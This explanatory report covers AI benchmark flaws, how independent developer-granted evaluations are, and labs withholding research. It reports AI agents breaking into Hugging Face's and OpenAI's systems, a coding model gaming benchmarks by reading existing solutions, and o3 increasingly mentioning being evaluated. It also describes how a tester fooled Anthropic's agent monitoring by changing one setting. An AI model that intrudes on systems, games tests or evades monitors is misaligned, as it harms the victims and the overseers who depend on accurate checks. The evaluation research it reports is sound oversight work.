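By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

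In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for example, was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, but the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the problem. The remaining seven had other flaws.

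The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, so if all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that. But OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may have been solvable.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model could repeat the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, worth 6.2 points. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a later release of the software, which contained the fix. OpenAI did not estimate how many points models gain this way overall.

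OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells models that compete on these tests. However, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) supports them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 look for flaws in benchmark tasks, and it flagged both problems that OpenAI used as examples, without having seen OpenAI's post. Princeton's researchers chose the kind of task that companies would compete on for more than two years, but OpenAI decided which problems to keep and when to drop the test.

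### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.37% at launch, and ARC Prize's revised paper raised that figure to 0.50% a month later. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model that solves a game inefficiently gets little credit.

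Models play through a harness, software that shows them the game and passes on their moves. ARC Prize uses the same simple harness for every company's models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed that harness for OpenAI's low scores. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise a long history instead, which OpenAI calls compaction. With retained reasoning and compaction both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

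When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with its Standard harness and with a Provider Adapter that uses OpenAI's settings. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows the scores and each run's cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
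| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The model was the same, so the choice of harness decided whether the test looked about two-thirds solved or completely solved.

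Both positions are reasonable. ARC Prize wants to compare companies under the same conditions, and believes a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI wants the test to match the way people use its models. The adapter is the better guide to a frontier system, because that system includes its tools and settings. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Identical conditions may still favour some models, though, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning.

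In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave the 99.9% score and called the test saturated. The Next Web, which had itself printed the comparison, reported that the figures that spread were 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still an eightfold improvement in a few months. ARC Prize, which kept control of the games and the testing but could not control which scores people repeated, now reports both results for each model and says that Astra's scores do not prove that it is a general intelligence.

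The scores also can't show whether ARC-AGI-3 changed how OpenAI trained Astra. The two settings behind the higher result were already part of OpenAI's products, and the improvement on the Standard harness could come from training on similar games or from general improvements in the model.

### FrontierMath and the money behind it

Some tests are too expensive for a small group to write without a sponsor. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with dozens of mathematicians, and its original problems typically take a specialist several hours, sometimes days. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns these problems and can see them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withheld.

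Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because their contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. It received permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and included a FrontierMath score among the headline results. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions. Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

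*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not trained on them or used them to guide the development of o3. No evidence has emerged that it did, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word. An o3 trained on the answers would also have scored well, so the announced score was not a severe test of o3's mathematical ability.

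The 50 withheld solutions help because a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on those problems. But with only 50 problems, the comparison could easily miss an advantage smaller than about 15 points. If a model scores about 40% on both groups, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points for the 50 problems, 6 points for the other 250, and 15 points for the difference between the two scores. Epoch AI was also still finalising the 50 problems when it published its clarification, a month after OpenAI announced the o3 result.

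Epoch AI has since acknowledged that OpenAI's access "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies equal access.

The problems also turned out to be less reliable than users had assumed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If each of these errors had caused the grading software to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Developers had been reporting results on that version for a year and a half. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the main set and 31.3% on the hardest problems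 in December 2025, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). These scores may have understated what the model could do.

OpenAI's funding and access made scores for its own models harder to trust, while the errors affected every company's scores. Epoch AI deserves credit for disclosing both problems, though it published the details of the sponsorship only after people complained.

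### Do the tests measure what their authors claim?

A benchmark can steer developers usefully only if a higher score means more of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined this property, called construct validity, in 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, with 29 expert reviewers.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About three quarters defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, particularly for broad ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

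Bean's team uses AIME, the test that appeared most often in launch announcements, as an example of the last problem. Competitors can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

The review is better evidence about the papers than about the benchmarks. A benchmark can be sound even if its authors never ran a statistical test. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and companies write a growing share of the benchmarks that matter at model launches.

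Wang's team ran an automated audit of 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks, some from recent frontier launches and the rest from a 2025 conference. It found major flaws, including wrong answers and vague instructions, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics but over 40% in medicine and in safety. The audit misses some flaws and wrongly flags others. In one benchmark, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed, and people who checked 11 of its other findings fully confirmed eight. But even if a third of the flags are wrong, the problem is widespread. Removing the flagged tasks also changed the ranking of the models, so the flaws don't affect all models equally.

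Criticism of this kind seems to have little effect on which tests companies report. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's appearances in that year's announcements came after the criticism. Companies might have reported it even more often without FutureHouse's review, but they did not abandon it.

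### Steering towards a score

Authors also can't decide what developers use their tests for. GPQA was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so its questions were designed to be too hard for non-experts to check the answers. It became the most popular test among Western developers, but they used it to measure a model's knowledge or reasoning. Only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, and others listed it under reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence".

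Optimising for a score can also raise it without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder got some of its benchmark results by reading existing solutions in the project's version history. Scores can also be inflated without cheating. Bean's team explains that researchers who keep only the methods that improve a popular benchmark end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular. This selection is also the best reason to think that popular tests influence development, since it would not happen if developers ignored the scores.

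Some academic concerns have almost no influence through launch announcements. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack's team collected measured bias or resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Companies usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents released with a model, which Baack's team did not study. The Oxford Internet Institute, where part of Bean's team works, points to regulation as another route, since the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". A regulator that requires a test could influence safety more than any launch announcement.

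Developers can also stop reporting scores on a test. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older academic tests, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The best models score too high on these tests for the results to distinguish them, but the omission could also be strategic. Either way, it makes smaller developers' models hard to compare with the frontier, because the strongest reported results for Indian models are on these tests.

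Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. They needed about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on the hardest part of FrontierMath, nine months after GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3%, though Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two results. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, on the more generous harness. Conferences usually take five or six months to publish a paper after the submission deadline, so academics who wait for peer review may publish a test that the best models have already nearly solved.

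One response is to build tests from unanswered questions. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom selected the problems, which are written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. No sponsor can look up the answers, and no model can have memorised them when the test starts. A company that trains for a higher score would also be training its models to solve problems that mathematicians care about. This approach works because software can check a new proof. A benchmark for medical advice would still need experts to decide which answers are right, and Wang's audit found that medicine was among the fields with the most flawed tasks.

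## How independent are findings made with access granted by a developer?

Outsiders can use benchmarks and public APIs to study what a released model does, but not what it could do without its safeguards or how its developer uses it internally. For that they need the developer to give them access to the model or its internals beyond the public product, on the developer's terms. This gives the company some control over research on its own product. OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark created a similar problem.

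*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and conclusions, and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue them over time. An evaluation by honest researchers can fail this definition, for example if their access ends before they can check a result.

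### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What outsiders can test with it | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| API credits | The same questions as any customer, with more trials | Who receives credits, how many, and whether to renew them |
| Early access | A model's behaviour before the developer decides whether to release it | Who tests, which version, and for how long |
| Access without safeguards or to internal reasoning | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and what a model was reasoning when it acted | Who tests, which version, for how long, and often what testers may quote |
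| Evaluators inside the company | Whether internal monitoring and security work as the company claims | Scope, length of stay, available data, and often redactions |

Credits mainly buy larger samples, such as the millions of answers needed to rule out a rare behaviour, which few university groups could afford. But the support is temporary. Adan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic grant credits per project, while Amazon's credits expire after 12 months. None of the programmes they examined renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what recipients may publish.

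With early access, evaluators can report a problem while the developer can still delay the release. However, the developer may keep training the model after the tests, so the results apply to the released version only if it is the one the evaluators tested.

Access to a model without its safeguards helps researchers test whether it lacks a capability. If a model refuses to write malicious software, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to or has only been trained to refuse. A version without that training can settle the question. Access to a model's reasoning, which companies often hide or summarise, can show whether the model suspected it was being tested. Versions saved during training are even more informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated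 rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Someone with only the finished model could have measured only the final share.

Evaluators inside a company can also examine how it uses its own models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The employee could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program by changing one setting, so the monitoring missed it. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The test could not rule out other flaws.

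### Do credits steer scientists towards closed models?

Credits could influence research even if no company interferes with a result, because recipients can usually spend them only on the provider's platform. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, looked for this effect in 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to extract each paper's funding from its acknowledgements and to judge whether the researchers had only mentioned a model, used it, or built on it. They compared papers from the same field and year, adjusting for the source of funding and other differences.

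About 82% of papers with no identified funding centred on an open-weight model. Papers that acknowledged industry credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to do so, and 4.1 points more likely to rely on a model available only through an API. Credits made no detectable difference to whether scientists used or extended a model. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were slightly more likely to extend a model and to choose an open-weight one, probably because a GPU can run any model its owner downloads.

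This evidence is fairly weak. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. About half of the 3.8-point difference disappeared after adjustment for model size, and among the 61,689 papers with complete country data the difference was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. Part of the link is also almost automatic, since a researcher with OpenAI credits will normally use OpenAI's closed models. Some scientists probably applied for credits because they had already chosen one of those models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan, who received OpenAI credits themselves, say they can't separate these explanations.

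Even if credits steer scientists towards closed models, that isn't necessarily bad for research on frontier systems, since most of the strongest models are closed. However, nobody can repeat the work once the company withdraws the model. The study also did not examine whether recipients report more favourable results, which would be the more serious form of influence.

### Who controls the infrastructure

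Adan's team divides control over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models, so that no provider can withdraw them at will. The team applied this distinction to 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, including these five:

| Project | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African researchers |
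|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in a 2025 international test of AI agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages | African researchers | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM, a small language model | African researchers | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition | African researchers | African researchers | High |
| SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | African researchers | African researchers | High |

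Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs, partly with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. The team chose the questions and published freely, but either company could have ended its access. Control of the design alone did not make any project in the sample more than partly independent.

That result is partly circular, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. More interestingly, neither of the two highly independent projects depended on a closed frontier model. Sunbird's study took about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $40 at $2 an hour. Its researchers could work independently for so little money because they could run everything they studied. Anyone who studies a closed model depends on a company that can withdraw it, so by this standard even a well-funded evaluator such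 as METR is only partly independent.

Money doesn't fully explain who has control either. Government AI safety institutes from ten members of an international network have published three joint tests, and the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third test, but Singapore's institute ran them. The reports don't record Canada, a rich country, running a model in any test. They also don't explain how the institutes divided the work, so Canada may have chosen that role.

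### Meta's election studies

The best-documented example of research that depended on a company's permission comes from social media. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with 17 outside academics on experiments testing how its platforms affected politics. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its hypotheses in advance and publish open access, and it planned to release anonymised data so that others could check the analysis. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. According to the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020), the academics took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish, though the company paid the participants' costs.

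The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Changing what users saw in their feeds, for example by removing reshared posts, did not measurably reduce political polarisation. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect.

Michael Wagner judged the Meta 2020 US election studies rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for future collaborations because it had "independence by permission" (Tech Policy Press, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Meta helped to shape the research questions, methods and workflow. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show only small effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does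 social media polarize voters?*. That would not make any result false, but the public first heard the results least likely to hurt the company. However, Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises and gave the academics most of the independence they asked for.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics objected to this reading. Experiments that change some people's feeds for a few weeks or months can't show how years of Facebook use have affected a whole country.

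In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, who were not part of the project, raised a more specific problem in *Science*. One of the experiments had compared Facebook's feed algorithm with a chronological feed. During the study, Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so users who kept the algorithm saw less misinformation than they normally would have. This made the algorithm look better than it usually was. The criticism does not address whether what people saw changed their political attitudes. But because Meta controlled the product as well as the terms of the research, it could change the algorithm at any time, even during a well-designed experiment. AI companies can also change the models behind their APIs.

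### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data.

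The three visitors received more than 70,000 messages that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. No outsider could have learned what these contained without OpenAI's help. To read all the transcripts during the visits, each visitor would have had to get through about 70 extremely long transcripts a day, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

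The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one agent that was directing much of the work. If they had kept to the original two-day plan, they might have published the mistake.

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They were therefore in a good position to describe what the agents did but not to find out why training had produced agents that would do it. The Decoder's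 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself says a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed METR to quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although METR's private report contained over 100. METR also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

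METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, roughly 14 times the cost of renting four H100s for 150 days. It also discloses that its staff knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but its disclosure is good evidence that an evaluator who wants to be invited back can feel pressure without explicit censorship.

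### The pledges of September 2026

Two months after the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators employee-like access too, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

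The first follow-up efforts were mostly proposals for carrying out the pledges. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluations, called for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and refuse payments that depend on their findings. Charnock's team, most of it from the research institute GovAI, published the more detailed terms in the table, which can be compared with METR's terms at OpenAI.

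| Term | METR at OpenAI | Proposal by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days over three visits | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Scope | One incident, within dates OpenAI set | At least internal monitoring, security controls and model alignment |
| Information | Data that OpenAI supplied, including more on request | Access equal to that of comparable staff, with reasons for any refusal |
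| Redaction | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Only sensitive information |
| Reporting | One public report | Detailed public reports at least every quarter |

The proposal also says that serious concerns should go to the company's board if a senior safety employee does not resolve them. Evaluators could rotate between assessments or wait before taking a job at the company, so that they don't become too close to it.

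Most of these ideas have precedents. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. A plant operator can't remove inspectors because it dislikes their reports, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a voluntary system may put companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because their problems become public while those of other companies stay hidden.

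The proposed terms don't specify who should choose the evaluators, and they don't guarantee that evaluators' contracts will be renewed. Both matter as much as redaction, because a company that can replace its evaluators can influence their findings without editing their reports.

### Access without an invitation

Many outsiders test models without asking the developer. To find out whether safeguards fail, they often have to break the developer's terms of use, and they then risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by AI companies not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. The US cybersecurity agency recommends a similar promise for people who look for security flaws.

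A safe harbour would help researchers whom no company would have invited, so it deals with the selection problem better than any form of embedded access. But it would give them no more access than customers already have. Companies would also have to define good faith, and a narrow definition could leave the most informative tests unprotected.

Governments can require developers to grant access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the law when the information it has requested is not enough. It may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever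 is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, it could impose these fines from August 2026.

This power belongs to the Commission, though it could appoint some academics as experts. The power removes the developer's control over selection, scope and renewal. Other rules leave the developer with more influence because it can still hire the people who examine it. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

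### Is restricted access better than none?

Defenders of these arrangements can reasonably reply that the alternative is often no information at all. Without Meta's cooperation, nobody could have run its experiments, and without OpenAI's, METR would not have seen the transcripts. Critics answer that companies get too much credit. One reader complained in the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access US investigators have after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

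Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have a serious flaw in their internal safeguards, and that evaluators with full access to all 100 find 80% of the flaws and raise no false alarms. They find 24 flaws and publish clean reports on the other 76 companies, six of which have a flaw that the evaluators missed. A company with a clean report therefore has about an 8% chance of a serious flaw, down from 30% before the assessment.

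| Terms of access | Flaws published | Clean reports | Chance of a flaw despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0 | 0 | 30%, with no report to go on |
| Full access, everything published | 24 | 76 | 8% |
| Companies redact half of the flaws found | 12 | 88 | 20% |
| Companies keep half of the flaws outside the scope | 12 | 88 | 20% |
| Companies redact every flaw found | 0 | 100 | 30% |

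In this example, restricted access is better than none for readers who know the terms, as long as some unfavourable findings get through. A reader who doesn't know about the restrictions will conclude from a clean report that the chance of a flaw is 8%, when it is really 20%. That reader would have been closer to the truth by ignoring the report and keeping the original estimate of 30%. If companies redact every flaw, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 30%, so the report is even more misleading. A limited scope can do as much damage as redaction, even though nobody removes anything from the report.

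The restrictions matter much less for unfavourable findings. A company that can redact a report has no reason to invent a flaw in its own systems, so a flaw that appears in the published report is probably real. METR's discovery of the gap in Anthropic's monitoring is therefore strong evidence, whereas a report on the same terms that found no gap would have been weak evidence that the monitoring worked. Similarly, Meta's influence over the agenda makes the small effects in its first papers less reassuring, but it would hardly have weakened a finding that its algorithm did harm.

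Restricted access can do harm if it replaces something better. If a government drops plans for compulsory inspections because companies already host evaluators, the restricted access should be compared with those inspections, not with having no access. There is no clear evidence yet that this has happened with AI.

Readers can account for restrictions only if they know about them. METR's agreement with OpenAI guaranteed that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, arguably the most useful concession it obtained. Evaluators who can't get full access should at least insist on the right to publish who chose them, what they could not examine, and what the company could remove.

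## How much do unpublished results inside the laboratories distort the public evidence?

Companies control access to their models and decide which of their own results to publish. When an academic paper proposes a better way to train language models, a laboratory can test the idea on models much larger than any university could afford, often within a series of progressively larger training runs that it needs anyway. The laboratory can then adopt or drop the idea without publishing the result, in which case the academics don't learn whether the idea worked at that scale, or whether anyone tested it.

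The public record of how academic ideas perform at frontier scale consists of results that companies chose to release. How misleading that record is depends on whether companies release some kinds of results more readily than others.

### What silence implies

Suppose, with invented numbers, companies test 1,000 academic findings at frontier scale and 40% of them hold. The companies publish 120 of the 400 confirmations (30%) and 30 of the 600 refutations (5%). Of the 150 published checks, 80% are confirmations, so anyone who treats them as a fair sample will think academic findings hold at frontier scale twice as often as they do.

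Silence is informative too. If h is the share of findings that hold, a the share of confirmations that companies publish and b the share of refutations, then

P(finding holds, given silence) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − b)]

With these numbers, that is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.57), or about 33%. The table also shows the result if companies publish both kinds of result equally often, or if the two rates are reversed.

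| Confirmations published | Refutations published | Confirmations among published checks | Chance that a finding holds, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 80% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 47.5% |

The published checks are far more misleading than the companies' silence. In every row, companies say nothing about most findings, so their silence about any one finding is weak evidence. It is even weaker if they never tested some of the findings. If they had tested only half, silence would lower the chance in the first row from 40% to about 37%.

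A reader who knew the publishing rates could recover the original 400 and 600 by dividing 120 by 0.3 and 30 by 0.05. But no outsider knows these rates, and the companies probably don't either.

Selective publication distorts individual results much less than it distorts rates, such as the share of academic ideas that still work at scale. Outsiders can't calculate those rates from the published record, but Moonshot AI's comparison of Muon and AdamW at 16 billion parameters is as reliable as the experiment behind it, however many other comparisons the company left unpublished.

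### Which results do companies hold back?

It isn't obvious which row of the table is closest to the truth, but for findings about training methods, the third may be more realistic than the first. A training method that saves a company a lot of money is worth more while competitors don't know that it works, so companies have a reason to hide confirmations. Publishing a refutation reveals less to competitors. Narang's team at Google and Zhao's at Tencent re-tested many Transformer modifications and got mostly refutations, and both companies let them publish the results.

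Companies have a simpler motive to withhold results about their own products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage in which two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

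Scientists told a newspaper that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Omitting the first makes Google look better and omitting the second makes OpenAI look better, so the net effect on the public evidence isn't clear. Nobody has counted the papers involved. A six-month embargo only delays a result, but many findings about frontier systems are out of date by then.

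Other AI companies became more secretive before DeepMind did. By early 2024, leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

In late 2025, four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this was part of why at least two members of its economic research team had left (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He now works at METR (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused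 of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

Several anonymous sources later told a journalist that an OpenAI executive had stopped or sidelined studies of AI's environmental effects, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, and ChatGPT's influence on career decisions. Saunders points out in *AI Politics 13* that this was the article's only claim based on anonymous sources.

These accounts are good evidence that some researchers felt restricted, but they can't show what the missing studies would have found. Outsiders can't easily do the studies themselves, because only OpenAI has full records of how people use ChatGPT. Everyone else has to rely on incident databases, old or heavily aggregated collections of conversations, and their own tests.

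### How much do AI companies publish at all?

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on bioRxiv, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. They looked for papers led by 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, had criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for making claims without published research.

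Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 AI unicorns (52.4%) had never led a paper. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations, with OpenAI receiving 39.4% of citations. In 2025 the unicorns led about 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or 0.1%. A company's valuation had practically no correlation with the number of its papers (0.017). Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

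The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it provides little evidence about frontier research as a whole. Its sample of start-ups excludes Google, which has published a lot of AI research. Many of the 317 firms apply AI to a product and may have had little to publish. A Hacker News commenter who works for an AI start-up noted that such firms often release code and blog posts instead of papers. Ioannidis and his colleagues acknowledge that they could not count research that circulated only inside a company or was published without the company's name. They also accept that protecting proprietary technology is a legitimate choice.

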